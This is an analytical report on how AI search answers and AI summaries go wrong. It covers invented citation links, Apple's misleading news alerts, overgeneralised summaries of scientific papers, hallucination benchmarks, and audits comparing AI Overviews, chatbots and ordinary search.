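The links under an answer may not all be pages the model used to write it. Google says its models look for more supporting pages while generating the response, but it does not explain how they match a page to a sentence or whether every linked page contributed to the text. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

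A link can be real and relevant and still not support the sentence it is attached to. One Overview said tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket-selling site, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. This can happen even when nothing is invented, as in weather answers. Overviews probably took temperatures from Google's live data while linking to forecast pages, and the numbers on those pages had changed by the time Xu and colleagues read them.

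A link can also point to a page that doesn't exist. An Overview should be fairly safe from this, since a page must be in Google's index before an Overview can link to it. But some systems let the model generate web addresses the same way it generates other text, and it can produce one that looks right but never existed.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often AI systems invent links. They tried every link in ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, and looked up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as invented if it didn't. Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many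 searches and write a long report with references.

| System | Links tested | Dead links, stale or invented | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

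(The ten systems' totals add up to 23,269 links, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090.)

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. The agents' combined rate depends heavily on Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not see inside either system.

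Every dead link given by GPT-4o and three other OpenAI search models was invented. A system that copies addresses from a search index should sometimes return a page that has since disappeared, so this suggests that the models were composing at least some addresses themselves.

In a second test, with 2,177 questions by experts in 32 fields, 8.2% of 168,021 links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. All the models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier. The method can also misclassify a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The study did not check whether the pages behind working links supported the claims.

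### Repairs and how well they work

The simplest repair is to withhold the answer. This seems to work for a particular embarrassing query, as *Fortune*'s reporters found with the glue search, but it is less reliable for the next unusual one. Google announced in March 2025 that it had limited Overviews on searches with little good material behind them, yet a year later one appeared for a search about hula-hooping traffic police. Across 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often Overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them. If Google were withholding mainly the answers most likely to be wrong, one might expect Overviews to be better supported in topics where they appeared less often.

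Google has also tried to keep bad pages out by revising its spam rules in May 2026, after Germain's test, to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the rules already applied when Germain's page got through, and the new wording alone will not stop similar pages.

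Google trains the model behind AI Mode to make fewer errors in the writing by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material. It also sets a higher standard for sources on health and money. Google gives no figures for the effect of either measure. Xu and colleagues found that health answers were the best supported of any topic, which is consistent with a stricter standard but doesn't show that it was the cause.

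Invented links are the easiest fault to repair, because a program can try each address. Rao and colleagues wrote such a program in 83 lines of code and let three models use it to correct their own references on 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure needs caution, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented after the repair, and every invented link is by definition dead. Between 10% and 20% of links could not be classified, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

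Checking whether a page supports a sentence is harder. Google says it designs Overviews to show only information that good web results support, but it does not explain how it enforces this. A check before display could work like the program Xu and colleagues built for their audit, which splits an Overview into single claims and has a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The program agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

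Such a check would probably have stopped the statement about Artemis II, but it would not catch every error. The step that splits the text into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of Overviews, and facts missed this way would go unchecked. A typical Overview contains 12 claims and eight links, so comparing them would add time and cost to every search. Google would also have to decide how strict the check should be, since the three judges in the video audit differed widely on the same claims. Germain's hot-dog title would still pass, because his page fully supported it.

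Google leaves readers to catch the remaining errors. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, advises them to click the links, check important information in more than one place and ask the question in several ways. Readers cannot switch Overviews off, but after each search they can choose a filter that shows only web links.

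## How summaries change the meaning of the text they are given

Unlike a search tool, a summary tool starts with the right text, so it has no query to misread and usually no pages to choose between. If that text is accurate, any false statement in the summary is a faithfulness error. But the model must leave out most of the text, and it can easily drop conditions and exceptions because sentences read well without them.

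Assistants do much the same work when they answer questions about the news, as do programs that write up medical and social work conversations.

### Kinds of distortion

The examples below about coffee and dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, are shortened from cases in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The other examples are invented.

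| Distortion | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | A fire broke out at a warehouse in Hull on Tuesday. | An electrical fire broke out at a warehouse in Hull. |
| Swapped subject | The union rejected the company's offer. | The company rejected the union's offer. |
| Lost qualification | A weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe way to control blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
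| Widened claim | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
| Omission that reverses the sense | The company made £3 million, but only because of a £10 million gain from selling its headquarters. | The company made £3 million. |
| Merged items | Dana can't make lunch on Friday. Your clinic appointment is on Friday at 3. | Dana can't make your clinic appointment on Friday. |

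The categories overlap. The dulaglutide summary leaves out the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, which also widens the claim. It adds the word "safe", which is not in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

The sentence about the £3 million is true, and the source supports it. But a reader will think the business is doing well, even though it would have lost £7 million without the sale. A checker that compares each statement in the summary with the original will find nothing wrong.

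### Apple's news alerts

In December 2024 some iPhones displayed an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of a health insurer, in New York. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

The line came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that had launched in the UK that week. One feature groups notifications and shortens each to a few words. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, this alert combined three stories, separated by semicolons. The other two, about the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria and a police raid on the South Korean president's office, were accurate, so nothing in the alert suggested that the first was false. If the first item came from a story about Thompson's murder, the summary kept the suspect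 and the shooting but changed the victim.

A headline is already a summary that an editor has written and checked. Apple's software shortened BBC headlines again on readers' phones, where nobody at the BBC could see the result. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he understood the summaries came from a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small enough to run on a phone and far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. He concluded that giving headlines to a language model without human review was irresponsible.

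The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment to BBC News. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, as UNB's *RSF urges Apple to scrap AI feature after misleading headline incident* reports. In a similar case earlier, on 21 November, an alert for three New York Times articles began "Netanyahu arrested", but the relevant article said that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot of the alert, which BBC News could not independently verify.

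On 16 January 2025 Apple released a test version of its iPhone software that switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. Other apps kept them, in italics to distinguish them from original text. Apple brought news summaries back later that year with iOS 26. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and Apple warns in the settings that a summary may change the meaning of a headline. A reader would have to open every alert to check for such changes, and the summaries were supposed to make that unnecessary.

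### Summaries of scientific papers

Widened claims are harder to notice than a false report of a shooting. To measure how often they occur, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts, the short overviews at the top of scientific papers, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

They classified a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

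- It made a general statement without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts had a broad conclusion, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that added "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

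| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, measured as the increase over the 20 original abstracts. The 26% comes from DeepSeek's response to the plain request. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the range for the three models was 60–73%, but the study's own abstract describes the full 26–73% range as the result "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy".

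Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26 times). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include the one broad claim needed to count. Users can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a request helps.

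Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. If 20% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions (odds of 1 to 4), about 55% of the AI summaries would (odds of about 1.2 to 1), which is less than three times the experts' share. The experts were a demanding comparison because they have less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do.

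The study measured wording and did not check whether the broader claims were justified. Some changes were probably harmless, since few readers will be misled by a summary saying that coffee "does not" rather than "did not" affect the heartbeat. Others matter more than the classification suggests. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also presents a correlation as a cause.

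Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The newer ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek generally did worse than the older models, while the Claude models stayed close to the original texts throughout. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters, whose preferences guide post-training, may reward confident and widely applicable answers. When the randomness with which a model picks tokens was at its lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a setting typical of chatbots. Developers can change that setting, but most chatbot users cannot.

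### How benchmarks score summaries

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI search systems, runs a well-known leaderboard of hallucination rates in AI summaries. In the current version, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, with instructions to use only information in the article and to keep the summary to a fifth of the article's length. A detection program, also made by Vectara, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as errors, but Vectara reports how often each model answered.

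When this version of the leaderboard appeared in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara sells the detection program and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the leaderboard. It keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the program's verdicts.

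Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests how well language models summarize, rewrite and answer questions about documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, each with a document and an instruction to rely on nothing else. Language models judge the answers and fail any that contain even one claim the document doesn't support. They also fail evasive answers, such as a reply that the company "faced challenges" when the user asked why revenue fell.

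The best score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark. A second version kept the tasks but replaced the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 74.2% on that version, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. These results are from December 2025 and predate today's leading models.

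A model that is better at answering questions from memory does not necessarily summarise more faithfully. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on answering from memory, against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was worse at keeping to the contents of a document.

The automatic judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested the new ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, on 320 answers that people had already rated. The results they report imply these counts:

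| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of 68 answers that people had failed | 35 | 22 |
| Failed, of 252 answers that people had passed | 42 | 69 |

The two new judges each passed between a third and a half of the ungrounded answers, little better than the original judges, which passed 32–56% of such answers in a different test. Yet people had accepted most of the answers that each new judge failed. People passed 79% of the 320 answers, while the two judges passed 70% on average. A published score may therefore be too low even though the judges miss many real errors, and a gap of a few points between two models means little.

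Even a perfect judge of this kind would miss some distortions, because it checks what an answer states and can overlook what the answer should have included. The summary "The company made £3 million", for example, contains no unsupported claim and is too specific to fail as evasive.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents another Vectara project, in which the judge model is first given examples of errors that people have marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 6.65% of cases on FaithJudge but failed 25.8% of the FACTS tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judges, so neither figure is the model's general error rate. ChatGPT-4o's underlying model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate on FaithJudge, about 16%. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries had broad conclusions after a plain request,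 compared with 40 of Claude's. Someone using the FaithJudge leaderboard to choose a tool for summarising medical research would miss that difference.

### Long, difficult and mixed texts

Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with the length of the article. Part of the increase could be because longer articles allow longer summaries, and one serious error can be enough for a summary to fail. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with five claims would have about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims would have about a 26% chance. Each claim would be just as reliable, but someone who needs the whole summary to be right would face a higher risk.

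Vectara also divided its articles roughly in half by difficulty. The easier half included texts such as a news feature about panic attacks, and the harder half included texts such as a technical manual for an electronic device. The models did consistently worse on the harder half.

FACTS Grounding provides less evidence about such material. Its documents can run to 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words, but they average only 2,500 tokens, and it excludes requests that need expert knowledge or complex reasoning. A court bundle or a patient's full medical record could be much harder.

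Neither benchmark measures what happens when a tool condenses several unrelated texts together. Vectara supplies one article at a time, and FACTS Grounding supplies one document or a set of reviews. The evidence on mixed sources comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Munich publishers that an AI answer confused with other firms. Apple's alerts are less clear evidence of errors from mixing sources, because the software separated the stories with semicolons and "Netanyahu arrested" distorted a single story.

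## How often deployed products are wrong

Auditors test a deployed product from outside by asking it questions and checking the answers. Published audits of AI search tools and chatbots report failure rates from under 10% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in which questions were asked, who judged the answers and what counted as a failure.

### Early tests of citations

Some of the first audits checked whether a system's sources supported its answers. Xu and colleagues cite *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), as evidence that earlier AI search systems made many unsupported claims. In 2024, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested how ChatGPT's search feature credited news publishers and found that it confidently named the wrong source in most cases.

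The Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in March 2025. According to Actuarial Review's *The Rise (and Perils) of AI Summaries in Search Engine Results*, the tools had to supply citation details that a person could easily have found in the first few search results. Together they got 60% wrong, often without expressing doubt. ChatGPT answered every question, while Microsoft's Copilot declined more than half. The test measured only how well the tools identified where a piece of news came from, not how often they got the news itself wrong.

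### News questions put to AI assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much broader test for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

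Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the answer added a slant that was not in its source. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. Significant problems were most often with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

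| Share of answers with a significant problem | Any kind | Sourcing | Accuracy, apart from quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. Without it, the figure would be about 34%. Its poor result came almost entirely from sourcing, where the journalists also penalised answers that had no direct source. Gemini's answers had the fewest significant factual errors, but when inaccurate quotations are included, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers.

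Many of the errors involved outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as Pope in some answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up a quotation from the city council. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

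The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they used the results to call for action by developers and regulators. The journalists could not favour one product because the assistants' names were hidden, but they could still have been too strict with all four. Project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated significant, which would have removed some false alarms but would not have found errors the journalists missed.

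The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC also switched from paid or business versions of three assistants to free ones, which may have hidden some improvement. But the broadcasters had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

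In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that studies press readership, presented a smaller version of the EBU study. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that PBC put 60 queries to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. PBC found at least one significant error in 46% of the answers, sourcing problems in 27% and serious accuracy problems in 19%.

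These figures look almost identical to the EBU's, but the match is partly a coincidence. PBC's table lists "no sources" for Gemini instead of a sourcing figure, and the 27% matches the average for ChatGPT (38%) and Perplexity (17%). Under the EBU's rules, an answer without a direct source has a significant sourcing problem, so both PBC's sourcing figure and its 46% would be higher. The accuracy figures are easier to compare, although PBC did not test Copilot.

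In Poland, a third of the answers on topics from national newspapers had a significant error, compared with 60% on topics from specialist magazines about subjects such as health, building and gardening. These figures are rough because each assistant was given only 60 queries, spread over four kinds of publication.

### When assistants stop declining

The EBU counted only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions, including some added by individual broadcasters. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, also saw refusals fall in its own chatbot tests, from 31% of prompts in August 2024 to none a year later. Over the same year, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

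If both percentages cover all of NewsGuard's prompts, the chatbots gave false information in 18 of every 69 answers in 2024, or 26%. If they had also answered the remaining prompts at that error rate, the overall share would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the actual increase. The other half could have come from the prompts they used to decline being harder than average, or from worse answers to the prompts they already answered.

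In a more recent audit, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on Forum AI's judgments about bias and suitable sources, which are harder to settle than factual errors.

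### AI Overviews against an answer key

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and the same number in February 2026, using questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. AI Overviews were wrong 15% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 9% of the time in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes one error, on a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

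By February, Google's answers were correct more often, but the linked pages were less likely to fully support the correct ones. The share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Star. As a share of all answers, those that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (63% of 85%) to about 40% (44% of 91%).

Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected, among other things, that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so even if Google was wrongly marked down on all of them, its error rate would still be about 6%. The faulty questions also cannot easily explain the improvement, since Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

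Google's other objection, that the questions don't reflect what people search for, is harder to answer. OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are probably harder than most searches. But each has a single short answer, while a typical Overview contains a dozen claims, any of which could be wrong. The error rate in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than 9%. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi, which can make mistakes.

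Google says Overviews are more accurate than Gemini 3 without search, which was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests. Oumi's 9% is consistent with that claim. But the two figures come from separate tests, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of searching. The Decoder also suggests that Google's search was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3, in which case searching may have helped by more than that difference.

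### AI Overviews against their own sources

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues took trending queries in 19 categories from Google's public lists and submitted them 55,393 times from a location in Virginia. They got 7,583 Overviews and could check 7,491 of them. They used a program built on the language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to compare 98,020 separate claims with the cited pages.

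| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. The 7.0% may include many true statements. The 2.7% are more serious because the evidence against each claim is on a page that Google cites, but a reader has to open the page to find it.

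Part of the 11.0% comes from the study's method. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim that Google took from a YouTube video would usually look unsupported. Of the 9,449 claims that were contradicted or not addressed, 5,658 appeared in Overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues treat this as a lower limit. The real figure is probably higher, because an Overview that cites one video usually cites several ordinary pages too.

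Forecast pages caused a similar problem because they changed before the researchers read them. In the climate category, where most searches were about the weather, only 48% of claims had support. School closures and product availability also change quickly. After the researchers removed searches about such changeable information from three other categories and excluded the climate category, support ranged from 85.9% for shopping to 94.8% for health.

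Health also had the best support before these corrections, but its figure comes from only 74 Overviews, compared with 2,782 for sport, which made up more than a third of the total. Audits focused on health questions are better evidence about medical answers. Xu and colleagues also warn that trending queries may not represent ordinary searches, particularly those on obscure or less urgent subjects.

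They describe source quality and support for claims as largely independent. If that is right, choosing more credible websites would do little to reduce unsupported claims. But they report no direct test of this, and their results by category suggest the two may be related. The five categories with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. That could be because Google takes more care over both in some subjects. Finding out would require a comparison within each category.

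In response to the study, Google told NPR (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026) that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can run related searches that go beyond the original question. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages, so a claim could pass whichever of them it came from. If Google also used pages it did not cite, that could explain some of the claims that no cited page addressed, but not those that a cited page contradicted. Readers would still have no way to check claims drawn from uncited pages.

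### Do the errors cluster?

The median Overview contained 12 claims. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, about 75% of 12-claim Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89^12).

Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the Overviews. The other 42% were fully supported, far more than the calculation predicts, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in some Overviews.

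The comparison exaggerates the clustering because Overviews vary in length. If half of them had four claims and half had 20, the average would still be 12, but independent errors would affect only about 64% of Overviews, because many of the short ones would contain no errors.

In 205 of the 7,491 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support. If errors were independent and every Overview had 12 claims, the expected number of such cases would be less than one. Very short Overviews account for some of the 205, since an Overview with only one claim falls below half if that claim is unsupported. Weather forecasts probably account for others. Misreading a page or searching for the wrong thing could also affect several claims at once.

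Because unsupported claims cluster in some Overviews, the 11% figure describes few individual Overviews well. Many have none, and a reader who finds one such claim has more reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

Checking one Overview also reveals little about the next one for the same search. When the same search produced Overviews on different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. The overall rate hardly changed when the researchers gave every distinct query equal weight, so the audit can measure the product's general performance even though the same search rarely produces the same answer twice.

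### How many errors an hour

The New York Times reported, based on Oumi's analysis, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview.

Xu and colleagues saw one on 13.7% of trending queries. Actuarial Review gives a much higher figure of 60.2% for 5 January 2026, from Advanced Web Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results. The assumption makes a large difference:

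| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers an hour, at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 51 million |
| 60.2% | about 31 million |
| 13.7% | about 7 million |

Even the corrected figures are rough, because neither share comes from a random sample of all Google searches. Half of the queries in Xu and colleagues' audit were about sport, and an Overview was nearly seven times as likely to appear when the query was a question. The 9% comes from trivia questions chosen for their difficulty, and Google may be more or less accurate on the searches that trigger an Overview. Many people will also scroll past the answer without reading it.

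The total also depends on whether we count unsupported claims or wrong answers. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained an average of 1.4 unsupported claims each. If 13.7% of searches produced similar Overviews, Google would display more than 100 million unsupported claims an hour, compared with 7 million wrong answers for the same number of searches and the same share of them with Overviews.

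### Why 9%, 11% and 45% cannot be ranked

The three best-known figures measure different things, so these audits don't show that AI Overviews are about five times as reliable as AI assistants.

| | 9% | 11% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | EBU, May–June 2025 |
| Product | AI Overviews | AI Overviews | Four AI assistants |
| Questions | Difficult trivia | Trending searches | News |
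| Unit | A whole answer | A single claim | A whole answer |
| What counts | The answer is wrong | The cited pages do not support the claim | A significant problem of any of several kinds |
| Judge | An AI model | An AI model | Journalists |

Counting errors by answer instead of by claim can be enough to reverse the ranking. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 58% of the Overviews contained something unsupported, which is higher than the EBU's 45%. But that comparison would be unfair to Google, because even a trivial unsupported detail counts towards the 58%, while the EBU's journalists counted only significant problems.

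The EBU's 20% figure for accuracy problems is more comparable to Oumi's 9%, since both concern false statements in whole answers. But the EBU study used news questions in several languages, and the broadcasters collected the answers about eight months before Oumi's second test. OpenAI had already replaced ChatGPT's default model by the time the EBU published its results.

The choice of questions can affect the measured error rate as much as the choice of product. In the EBU audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing. The share was 47% for answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, with the same assistants and the same rules.

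Rankings of the assistants also vary between studies. Perplexity did best in both the EBU and the Polish audits, but gave false information in 47% of its responses to NewsGuard's prompts, the second-highest share that Axios reports. Gemini did worst in both audits, but was among the best on NewsGuard's prompts, giving false information in 17% of its responses. An assistant that gives few sources will do badly when journalists grade its sourcing, but it may still recognise a false story.

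Comparisons over time are more reliable when the auditor keeps the questions and rules the same, as Oumi did. Its two rounds are good evidence that AI Overviews became better at answering SimpleQA questions, whatever their accuracy on other searches.

### The comparison with ordinary search

None of these error rates shows whether people would have done better without the AI answer. Web pages contain mistakes too, and The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have been better. An Overview does not leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have clicked on a page with the same mistake.

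Xu and colleagues compared the sources but not the answers. They used a website credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. Social media and other sites where users post without strong editorial control supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the links in Overviews.

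But someone who uses ordinary search may look only at the top of the page. The first result averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the sites cited in Overviews for the same searches. The cited sites scored higher only when the comparison included results further down the page. A credible website can also be wrong, and Google can misreport it, so these scores don't show which method gives people better answers.

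In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled. NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks and reports that the chatbots corrected the false story in about three-quarters of cases.

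To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the false story. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and the search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by people.

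The scoring rules were generous to both search engines and chatbots. A results page passed if it had one sound link among several false ones, even though a reader might never click on it. A chatbot that repeated the false story avoided a complete failure if it added a caveat near the end. Meta AI did this when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It wrongly attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

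AI summaries on search pages did worse than chatbots. Across Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, they corrected the false story more than half the time, but they failed completely at a higher rate than ordinary search results. Google's Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and corrected most of the stories. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to correct the story. The combined result is therefore weak evidence of how well Google's summaries work.

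Google said its products had done well but disagreed with the method. It said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal searches. Microsoft pointed to its advice that users review the sources. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions NPR sent to Microsoft, so repeating the test with the same questions would make Bing look better than it is on new ones.

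The test is small, since all 300 results in the main comparison concern the same 15 stories. All the questions were in English. A quarter of the search pages came from Yandex, a Russian search engine, which may have raised the failure rate for ordinary search because some of the stories were Russian propaganda. A chatbot can also help with a question about a planted story by recognising an unreliable source, as ChatGPT did when it traced a figure about a petition in Taiwan to Chinese state media, but that ability is less useful for a question about a museum's opening date.

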